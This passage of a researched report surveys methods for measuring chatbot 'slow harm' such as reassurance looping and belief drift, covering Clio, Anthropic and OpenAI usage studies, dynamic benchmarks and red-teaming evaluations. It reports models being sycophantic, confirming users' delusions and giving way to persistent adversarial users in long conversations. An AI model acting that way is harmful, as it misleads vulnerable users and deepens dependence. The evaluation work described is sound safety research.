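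But if the pain had spread to her arm since the night before, that reminder could be dangerous, because she could be having a heart attack despite her earlier false alarms. The system would have to check each message for new symptoms before using the note, and let the crisis classifier and any medical safeguards override it.

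## Measuring slow harm across all users

A monitor that follows Ruth from night to night has to keep notes about her health and her doubts. A company can find out how common cases like hers are, or whether a new model has made them more common, without keeping notes on anyone. It can have software label a large sample of conversations and show its staff only the totals.

### How Anthropic's tool works

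Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose and now calls Anthropic Insights. A language model reads the conversations, and analysts see only the groups that the software sorts them into. A run has six steps:

1. **Extraction.** The software records facts about each conversation, such as its length. A model also answers a question about it, such as "What is the user worried about?", under instructions to leave out private details.
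2. **Clustering.** The software turns each answer into an embedding and groups answers with similar meanings.
3. **Minimum sizes.** It discards any group that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. **Description.** A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
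6. **Sorting.** The software arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

The third step counts accounts as well as conversations, so ninety near-identical chats from Ruth could not form a group on their own. This protects her privacy, but it also hides rare problems. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the tool is no use for finding rare behaviour or proving that a pattern is absent.

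In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, the tool put 94% under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information was found in the final groups. These results are encouraging, but recognising that a chat is about chest pain is much easier than recognising that it is part of a repeated, harmful pattern. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so the method is cheap enough to try.

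Anthropic's safety staff use a less private version to look for people breaking the rules. It has no minimum sizes or audit, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. A company that promises anonymous measurement should specify which version it means.

Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic reports that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody can read the conversations to check. Some questions that worked well on a public set of chats failed on real Claude conversations. A company can reduce this risk by testing its questions on conversations that users have agreed to share.

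### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, used this approach to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It sampled 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation on the three distortions and the four amplifying factors. It also wrote short descriptions of the behaviour it found, which the software grouped and summarised.

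The table shows approximate rates among all the sampled conversations, from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
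| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations each day.

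The researchers also looked for signs that potential distortion had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may not return to the same chat to say so.

#### How accurate the ratings are

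To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly the same level as that person in 74% of the 350 ratings.

The test on 50 conversations doesn't establish how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many severe cases. The 1,140 conversations rated severe for reality distortion make up about 1% of those that passed the screening. If the model wrongly gave that rating to 1% of harmless conversations, nearly all the severe cases could be mistakes. The test is far too small to rule this out.

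The screening, by contrast, causes undercounting. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have given at least one moderate or severe rating. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

#### Which conversations carry the most risk

The differences between topics are large enough to be informative despite these errors. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for both "health and wellness" and "society and culture", and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

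If many of a company's users moved from coding to relationship advice, its overall rate of slow harm would rise even if the chatbot handled each topic exactly as before. The company should therefore publish its rates by topic.

In the groups where beliefs were at risk, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on, but it usually stayed at about the same level where users handed over value judgments or decisions.

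One group is relevant to looping, which the rating scheme has no category for. The software titled it "Compulsive Reassurance-Seeking and Anxiety Regulation". These users asked versions of the same question over 50 to 200 or more exchanges, although Claude had already answered it. Many recognised what they were doing and carried on. Grouping descriptions can thus uncover a harm that nobody had thought to define, and a company could then write a category for it and count it properly. But this group covers only loops within long chats, so it would not include someone who asked the same question in a new chat each night.

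#### A rise over time, and higher ratings from users

Because Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, the researchers studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the trend. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp increase, but the rise unfolded over several months. The people giving feedback may also have changed. For instance, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people have a reason to report a failed task, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. The trend is a good reason to investigate,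 but it doesn't show that Claude became more harmful.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have followed Claude's advice against their own values, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases. People who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations highly.

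User satisfaction is a poor measure of slow harm, because a model that encouraged more belief drift could look like an improvement. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common disempowering replies were, so ordinary training may not remove the problem.

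### Conversations are not people

The study's main limitation is that it rates each conversation separately and doesn't follow people over time. Even if the sample included all ninety of Ruth's chats, the results wouldn't show that the same person came back every night.

Researchers also can't convert the share of conversations into a share of people. Suppose that 1,000 users have 100 conversations each, and 76 of the 100,000 conversations are severe. Those 76 could come from 76 people (7.6% of users) with one severe conversation each, or all from one person. The first case would suggest that the chatbot occasionally lapses with many people, and the second that one person is in serious trouble.

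A company can tell whether flagged conversations are concentrated in a few accounts or spread across many without anyone reading a chat. Software could count the flagged conversations on each account over several months, then report only how many accounts had none, one, two to five, or more than five. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and suggests that studying users could help it respond to sustained patterns.

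### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of users show signs of three problems in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, and the last column applies OpenAI's rates to that number.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, if 800 million use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
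| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some people show more than one kind of sign. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure beside it because it also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. None of the figures counts diagnoses. OpenAI doesn't publish its detectors' error rates, and with problems this rare, a small change in those rates could greatly change the estimates.

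A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the problem lasts. If the same people show signs of heightened attachment every week, 0.15% of users are affected over a year. If different people show them each week, the yearly figure could approach 8%. OpenAI could help distinguish these cases by publishing the share of people flagged in one week who were also flagged a month or six months earlier.

Only the third row measures a slow harm directly. The first row would not include milder belief drift like Ruth's, and there is no estimate for looping.

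OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates of these rates. It reported that a model update cut unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by around 80% in real use. That figure measures how ChatGPT responds to people who already show signs of attachment, so it doesn't show that fewer people became attached.

In October 2026, OpenAI published figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The second figure gives the share of very heavy users, but neither shows how many teenagers were dependent on ChatGPT.

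### Sycophancy when people ask for guidance

A company can also measure how often its chatbot does something that may contribute to slow harm. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy this way. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives.

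An automated classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people asked for guidance. The rate was higher for spirituality (38%) than for relationships (25%), but relationships produced the most cases because people asked about them much more often. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

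Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% against 9%). Anthropic used the patterns it found to create training examples for later models. It then gave those models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things also changed between the models, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new examples.

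Filtering for unique users stops the heaviest users from dominating the results, but it also removes the repetition that defines looping. Someone who asked about the same relationship every night would look like someone who asked once.

ChatGPT may receive even more of these requests. About 15% of its conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document reported on by The New York Times and cited in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). In Anthropic's sample, about 6% of conversations sought guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships, although the two companies may define the categories differently.

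### How to find out whether the chatbot is the cause

None of these figures measures whether a chatbot made anyone worse off. Anthropic points out that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed someone's mind or who they would have asked instead. But a company can run experiments that outsiders can't, because it decides which users get which version of the chatbot and when.

#### Staggered releases

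Companies often release updates gradually. If they choose the order at random, they can compare people who have the update with people still waiting for it. Suppose a company gives a warmer model to three random groups, one month apart. Each month, it measures the share of users in each group who ask the chatbot to make most of their decisions. The figures are invented, and bold marks the months when a group has the new model.

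| Group | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | **2.3%** | **2.5%** | **2.7%** |
| B | 2.0% | 2.1% | **2.3%** | **2.6%** |
| C | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% | **2.4%** |

The rate rose slightly in February even without the new model, so comparing group A with its own past would exaggerate the effect. In March, group B's rate was 0.2 percentage points above group C's after one month with the new model, and group A's was 0.4 points above group C's after two months. We would expect the effect of a slow harm to grow with exposure in this way.

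This comparison works only if users get the new model in random order. If volunteers or paying customers got it first, the differences might reflect the kind of people they are. The comparison also becomes much weaker in April, when everyone has the new model.

#### Held-out groups

To measure effects that take longer to appear, a company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for, say, six months. It should decide in advance what evidence would end the experiment early, since one group may be getting a more harmful version.

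Holding out a group that doesn't get a safeguard can also test whether the safeguard works. OpenAI reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but many of those teenagers might have stopped anyway.

To find out whether reminders get teenagers to stop using the chatbot, the company could randomly withhold some reminders and record when each would have appeared. If 45% of teenagers stopped within five minutes with a reminder and 40% stopped without one, the reminder would account for only five percentage points. The company should also check how many came back half an hour later.

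#### Linked surveys

A company needs surveys to measure outcomes that don't appear in chats, such as seeing friends less. It could survey a random sample of users in both groups before the change and again several months after it, and, with their consent, link their answers to the version they used.

Many people will ignore the survey, which is a serious problem if the two groups ignore it for different reasons. If a warmer chatbot made lonely people more willing to answer its maker's questions, measured loneliness would be higher in the group using that chatbot even if it had made nobody lonelier.

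### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects require large experiments. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d (80% power).

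| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group | Invitations per group if 5% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 390 | About 7,800 |
| 0.1 | About 1,600 | About 31,000 |
| 0.05 | About 6,300 | About 126,000 |
| 0.02 | About 39,000 | About 785,000 |
| 0.01 | About 157,000 | About 3.1 million |

The OpenAI and MIT trial had roughly 330 people in each of its text and voice groups, which by this formula is enough to detect effects of about 0.22. Only a company with a very large number of users could easily look for an effect of 0.02.

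Even an effect this small can be important. If we assume the same bell curve as in the earlier example of a warmer chatbot, it would put about 7% more people beyond a cutoff of three standard deviations, or roughly 73,000 more among 800 million users.

Surveying people before the change lets the experiment use fewer people, because the company can adjust for each person's starting score. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls by about half, from 39,000 to 20,000 per group.

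Detecting a change in the number of rare cases takes many more people than detecting a change in an average. Suppose an update raises the share of dependent users from 0.15% to 0.18%. With a perfect test for dependence, the company would need about 287,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With a test that catches 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would need about 2.5 million per group, because false alarms would far outnumber real cases. A large company could still study that many people with automated labels, but not with a survey.

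### Compared with what?

An experiment with a held-out group shows whether the new model is worse than the old one. It can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot, because both groups have one. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the same use can look harmful, harmless or beneficial depending on what researchers compare it with.

| Comparison group | What it assumes people would otherwise do | What the comparison can show |
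|---|---|---|
| Users of the old version | Keep using the older model | Whether an update made things worse |
| People who give up the chatbot for a month | Find their own substitute | Whether the product leaves people better or worse off |
| People on a waiting list | Wait for help they know exists | Whether the chatbot is better than waiting |
| People who use a search engine | Look up the answer themselves | Whether the chatbot is worse than searching |
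| People who talk to a stranger | Find someone willing to listen | Whether talking to a person helps more |
| People who talk to a close friend | Have a friend who is free | Whether the chatbot is a poor replacement for friends |

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that a chatbot can ease loneliness about as much as another person. Tappin points out that the other person was an anonymous stranger, and that loneliness didn't fall among people who watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. A chatbot could therefore seem helpful for people who would otherwise watch videos and unnecessary for those who would otherwise talk to someone. A therapy chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks, compared with a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may itself make people feel worse, which would exaggerate the benefit.

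For someone like Ruth, a search engine may be the most realistic comparison. Tappin cites experiments on beliefs about crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, but their beliefs were no more or less accurate than those of people who searched the internet. The experiments didn't involve anxious people asking about their own bodies every night, so they can't settle whether a chatbot is worse than a search engine for health anxiety.

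Asking people to give up a chatbot for a month makes the fewest assumptions, because participants choose what to do instead. Researchers have run similar experiments with social media. But the people who depend most on a chatbot are probably the least likely to agree, or to last the month, so the results may understate the harm to them. Tappin also recommends time-use diaries and repeated short surveys to learn what chatbots are replacing.

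The alternative to the chatbot can also change over time. On the first night, Ruth could have relied on the friend she had told about the twinge. By night 51, she had stopped asking her friends, so without the chatbot she might have had only a search engine. Tappin raises a similar problem for society as a whole, since the friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot. An experiment that takes away a long-time user's chatbot would therefore compare the chatbot with the support that person has left, and could miss the harm of losing the rest.

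## Testing a model for slow harm before release

Experiments on users can reveal slow harm only once a model has reached them. Before release, a company has to rely on simulated users, which may not react the way real people do.

### How to build a test

1. **Write user profiles.** Each profile describes a person's circumstances, what they want from the chatbot and how they react to its replies.
2. **Simulate long conversations.** One model plays the user, and the model under test replies.
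3. **Score the replies.** A third model, the judge, applies written rules, and people check a sample of its decisions.
4. **Compare the simulations with real conversations.** If the test predicts far more or far fewer bad replies than real users receive, the company has to revise it.

A profile for Ruth might state that she feels a twinge most nights, calms down for an evening when the chatbot reassures her, and rephrases her question when it doesn't. The test also needs a profile of someone who has the same twinge, asks once and goes to sleep. Without that profile, the company couldn't tell a model that handles looping well from one that is curt with everybody.

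*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a testing system that combines five vulnerabilities, including obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, with six things a user may want, such as dependence or confirmation of a belief. Morrin adds that tests should also include people with no apparent vulnerability. The case of Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, supports this.

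The company also has to decide where the user's messages come from.

| Source of the user's messages | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A script written in advance | Every model faces the same user | The user gets worse however good the replies are |
| A model that reacts to each reply | Good and bad replies lead to different conversations | No two models face the same conversation for long |
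| A real conversation, with a new final reply | The user is real | Only one reply comes from the new model |

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write 2,160 scripted scenarios based on 18 reported cases of severe harm. Each scenario follows the clinical stages of a condition. In one, a young child named Mia starts with bedtime chats, later hides the chatbot from her teacher, and finally threatens to smash her iPad if the chatbot doesn't come back. Because Mia is scripted, she reaches that point even if the model spends the whole conversation encouraging her to talk to her mother.

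OpenAI tried the third approach for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). It took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. Software then labelled the new replies. OpenAI forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% of replies to 0.02%.

To check the method, OpenAI also replayed the old model on its own conversations and compared the results with what had happened. For the kinds of disallowed content it measured, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This is a good example of the fourth step, but a single new reply can't show how the conversation would have gone over the next fifty.

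### OpenAI's dynamic benchmarks

OpenAI's "dynamic benchmarks" use a simulated user who is meant to be realistic but difficult. The user adapts to the model, and the conversation can go differently each time. OpenAI runs separate tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Software checks every reply against OpenAI's own content policies, and the score is the share that comply. OpenAI's older tests checked only the last reply in a fixed conversation.

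The table gives the scores that OpenAI published in August 2026, when it replaced ChatGPT's default models.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update (predecessor) | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

On emotional reliance, the share of replies that broke the policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI describes only the drop on self-harm as statistically significant. If replies were independent, about 240 per model would normally be enough to make this difference significant. Either the test was small, or the violations came in clusters, which carry less information than the same number of independent violations. OpenAI doesn't publish the number or length of the conversations, so outsiders can't tell which.

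A model with a score close to 1 can still commit violations in many conversations. If each reply had a 0.961 chance of complying, independently of the others, a conversation with 50 replies would have only a 14% chance of containing no violation (0.961⁵⁰). For the predecessor, the chance would be 58%.

This calculation illustrates the metric and does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails in real use. OpenAI built the tests around situations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Violations also tend to cluster. With a score of 0.961, they could all fall in 4% of conversations, or every 50-reply conversation could contain one or two. OpenAI could show how widely they are spread by also publishing the share of conversations with at least one violation.

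Unlike the August tests, OpenAI's experiments on live traffic showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been unlike real ones, or the live experiments may have been unable to detect a small change in rare replies.

A company should also test a model at the settings its users will have, because settings affect the results. The August tests used the lowest level of reasoning effort because most people use ChatGPT that way. In July, OpenAI had tested the versions that reason before they reply, and in those tests GPT-5.6 Sol beat its predecessor on emotional reliance, 0.953 to 0.915.

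OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three dynamic tests. This is encouraging, but a test built from older models' failures can make a newer model look safer than it is, because the newer model may have different weaknesses. A company can reduce this bias by adding new situations before each release, including some that no earlier model has failed.

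### Why Anthropic's scores look so much lower

Anthropic's multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm score each conversation as a whole rather than reply by reply. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60% without a system prompt, meaning it behaved appropriately throughout 60% of the conversations. The 14-point margin of error suggests that the test included only about 50 conversations.

Morrin infers that Anthropic's December 2025 tests ran to 15 turns. By the same calculation as before, a model with a score of 0.961 would get through 15 replies without a violation only 55% of the time, so a model with 60% isn't necessarily far worse. The two companies also test different subjects under different rules, so their scores can't be used to rank their models.

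With the Claude.ai system prompt, the same model scored 94%. Developers who build their own products on the model may not use that prompt, so both figures are useful. But both concern acute danger, and a model could score well while encouraging dependence.

Anthropic has also released two tools that automate this kind of testing. As Morrin explains, Petri helps researchers find ways a model fails, and Bloom measures those failures.

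### What happens as a conversation gets longer

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested whether models hold their position against a user who won't give up. They used three openly available models and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the request.

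For short conversations, the researchers had each side write two alternative messages at every turn and followed every branch. For long ones, they followed 2,500 single paths for each combination of model and request. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

| Position in the conversation, counting both sides' messages | Model replies so far | Safe replies at that point |
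|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85–100% |
| 11 | 6 | 38–61% |
| 101 | 51 | 15–44% |

Most of the fall happened within six replies, so even a fairly short conversation can reveal much more than a single question. The classifier generally rated the user's later messages as safer, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely, but caution that harmless wording can also disguise a harmful request.

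The study used only two requests and one automated judge, so it can't show how common this is, and nobody in it was becoming dependent on anything. But Ruth is persistent too, so a company could keep the study's design, replace the harmful goal with a request for reassurance, and check whether the model still helps her tolerate uncertainty at the fifty-first reply.

The decline isn't inevitable. Morrin describes a 40-turn test of self-harm conversations that OpenAI published in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew, while the October version stayed more stable. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose as the user's condition became more severe, from 76.4% at the first clinical stage to 93.0% at the fourth.

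The first stage most resembles slow harm because the signs are still faint. GPT-5 also did worst on addiction, which in this study included chatbot overuse like Mia's. It improved the situation in 71.6% of replies about addiction and 95.4% of those about depression. A good average score across different kinds of crisis can therefore hide poor performance on the harms that develop most gradually.

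#### Searching for the worst case

Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) looked for failures more aggressively in *MHSafeEval*. A model played a therapy client, based on one of 58 profiles, in conversations of up to ten turns. The counsellor was one of eight other models. Each attempt aimed to produce one of 28 kinds of failure. Each kind pairs one of seven harms, such as encouraging dependency or dismissing someone's feelings, with one of four roles the counsellor might play in causing it.

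If the judge rated the harm below 2 on a five-point scale, the software revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. Depending on the model, the attacks succeeded in 52.9% to 87.3% of cases without revisions and 91.4% to 99.7% with them. Encouraging dependency was among the easiest failures to produce, with a first-attempt success rate of at least 86.2% for every model.

These rates measure how often a determined search finds a failure. A model that failed one attempt in ten at random would have a 47% chance of failing at least once in six attempts. The comparison between long and short conversations is more useful. Limiting conversations to one turn lowered the success rate from 98.0% to 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 97.8% to 50.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

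The low threshold for harm is a particular problem when testing for belief drift. In one example, a client says that coworkers are leaving them out of meetings on purpose. The counsellor calls exclusion painful and gently suggests considering other explanations. Lee and colleagues count this as level 2 gaslighting, which is enough to fail. Yet a chatbot that never suggested another explanation would be sycophantic, so a company that trained a model towards such a score could make belief drift worse. Human raters also agreed least on this kind of case.

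GPT-4o-mini played the client, revised the attacks and judged the results, so any systematic error it made about good counselling could affect all three tasks. The researchers also left out the largest models because of cost.

### Recognising distress without acting on it

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with matched pairs of conversations. They drew on 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion to create 30 profiles. In one version of each conversation, the user became increasingly distressed and finally expressed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. In the other, the user went through the same distress but also held a delusion, for example that the chatbot was a god. Any systematic difference in the replies should come from the delusion.

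The study covered six models and 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each. With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of replies, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%.

The smaller models also became less likely to direct the user to sources of help. In the final phase, OLMo-3-7B did so in 37.2% of replies to users who were only distressed and 8.3% of replies to those who also had a delusion. It could still detect the distress. When the researchers had models assess the user before replying, every model identified moderate distress in at least 88% of final-phase messages, with or without a delusion.

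Testing whether a model can recognise a problem is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it does next. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each time a model accepts the user's premise, it becomes harder for the model to stop going along with that premise later. Longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer offers of help in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44), but with slightly more in the matched conversations (0.26). These correlations don't establish cause, but they fit the earlier finding that chatbots tend to repeat their own endorsements of a delusion.

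The researchers then used the simulations to compare safeguards on the four open models. When the models assessed the user's distress before each reply, they gave fewer harmful replies to users in ordinary distress, but not to users with delusions. They confirmed delusions significantly less often only when they checked for a delusion and also wrote themselves a recommendation for how to respond. That safeguard depended on the models' checks for delusions, which were unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B detected delusions in 62% of messages that had none.

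Matched pairs would work well for testing slow harm. A company could simulate Ruth alongside a user who asks equally often but brings a new test result each time. If the model responds to both in the same way, it isn't adjusting to Ruth's repeated asking without new results.

### How much should the judge see?

Morrin argues that evaluators should score the whole dialogue. A single grade for the last reply can't show when the user's certainty began to rise, whether the chatbot challenged a contradiction, or whether it offered help once and then dropped the subject. Morrin wants evaluators to report such changes turn by turn. They could also report how many turns usually pass before the first warning sign, much as medical researchers measure the time until a relapse.

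Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instead showed their judge, GPT-5-mini, one message and one reply at a time, without the earlier conversation. They were concerned that the judge's rating of the tenth reply would depend on the previous nine. After nine bad replies, a judge might mark down a good one, or accept a bad one because it resembles the rest. Hiding the history lets the researchers identify which reply was inappropriate for the message it answered.

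Their judge did receive a description of the scenario, including the harmful pattern and the expected outcome. This gave it some context but may have introduced a different bias, since it could see the expected harm to the user before assessing any replies.

A test can show the judge the conversation history and still score each reply. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) did this with 2,100 replies from three OpenAI models. On average, GPT-4o scored 8.41 out of 10 for detecting a crisis and GPT-5-mini scored 9.20. The difference was much larger in a scenario about a child who self-harms, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 during the early disclosures and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

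Hiding earlier turns from the judge is a reasonable way to get independent judgments about acute danger. It doesn't work for looping, because each reply to Ruth can look fine on its own. Aquilina and colleagues compromised by showing their judge up to three earlier turns, but the judge would still miss a question that came back after an hour of other conversation.

A company could score each conversation twice, with one judge that sees single exchanges and another that sees the whole conversation. Replies that pass the first check but fail the second are the most likely to reveal slow harm. To limit the influence of earlier replies, the company could give a third judge a short factual record instead of the full text, such as "the chatbot has answered this question six times, and the user has added nothing new". If the second and third judges disagreed, a person should read the conversation.

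### Simulated users are not patients

Two raters with clinical training checked Aquilina and colleagues' simulated users. Agreement between their ratings and what was intended was 0.81 for the level of distress but only 0.57 for the presence of a delusion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So even a carefully written simulated user may not convey what the researchers intended.

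A simulated user can also drift out of character. Salmani and Lewis told their simulated users to keep pursuing a harmful request, but the classifier rated many of the later messages harmless. Those messages could be a subtler form of persuasion, or the model playing the users may have been drifting out of its role. A test of looping would be useless if the simulated Ruth accepted the first sensible explanation and had no trouble sleeping for the remaining 89 nights.

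One way to check simulated users is to mix their conversations with real ones, shared with consent, and see whether clinicians can tell them apart. OpenAI did something similar for coding tasks in its July tests. A model had to pick the real record from each pair, and it picked the simulated one 42% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But clinicians might find every sentence from a simulated user believable and still not know whether its reactions are realistic, such as whether a real person would have calmed down.

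### Small judge errors can hide large differences

Human raters agreed well with Aquilina and colleagues' AI judge on safety (values from 0.72 to 0.82), but less on aspects of empathy (0.31 to 0.55). Detecting slow harm often depends on judgments about empathy, such as whether a warm reply supports someone or draws them in. Keeman and Keeman also cite research in which superficial features, especially apologetic wording, flipped AI judges' preferences about safety by up to 98%.

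Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies. One model breaks the rules in 1% of replies and another in 2%.

| | Real share of violations | Share flagged by the judge | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 2.9% | 0.971 |
| Model B | 2% | 3.8% | 0.962 |

Model B is twice as bad, but the judge flags only about 30% more of its replies. If the judge were slightly more lenient towards Model B's writing style, even that difference in flagged replies could disappear. Before a company concludes that an update is safe because its score hardly changed, people should check a random sample of replies from both models, including some that the judge passed.

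### Fitting ninety nights into an afternoon

Even long simulated conversations are short compared with those in which slow harm develops. Morrin notes that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours. The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* went from small talk to thoughts of self-harm in 16 turns, and Salmani and Lewis's longest conversations contained only 51 replies. Over a long spiral, a real person can also lose sleep, stop seeing friends or find new evidence, but a simulated user does these things only if someone writes them into the simulation.

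Morrin recommends calibrating short tests against longer ones. A company could run the short test on every version of a model and a much longer one occasionally, to see whether the same models do badly on both. If a model passes a five-turn test but fails a hundred-turn one, the short test isn't a safe basis for release.

The long test for looping should also consist of separate chats. A company could simulate Ruth in 90 dated conversations and give the model whatever memory the real product would have. Between chats, a script would update her circumstances, so that she gets a normal heart tracing before night 23 and has stopped asking her friends by night 51. With 30 such profiles and five replies a night, the test would need 13,500 replies per model, which any large developer could afford.

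The company should decide in advance what the model has to do:

- By night 51, it should recognise that it has already answered the question, if the product's memory allows this, and not simply repeat the full reassurance.
- On night 90, it should not accept without evidence that her doctors are hiding something.
- If she reports on a randomly chosen night that the pain has spread to her arm, it should tell her to get emergency help.

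The third requirement prevents a model from passing by brushing off every question about her heart.

Such a test can show what the model does over ninety nights, but the effect it shows on Ruth depends on what the company wrote in her profile. If the company wrote that she becomes less anxious when the chatbot declines to reassure her, declining will look like a success. Morrin argues that transcripts can't supply this information, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Researchers should therefore have real participants hold short conversations, then ask them how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, and later ask how they slept.

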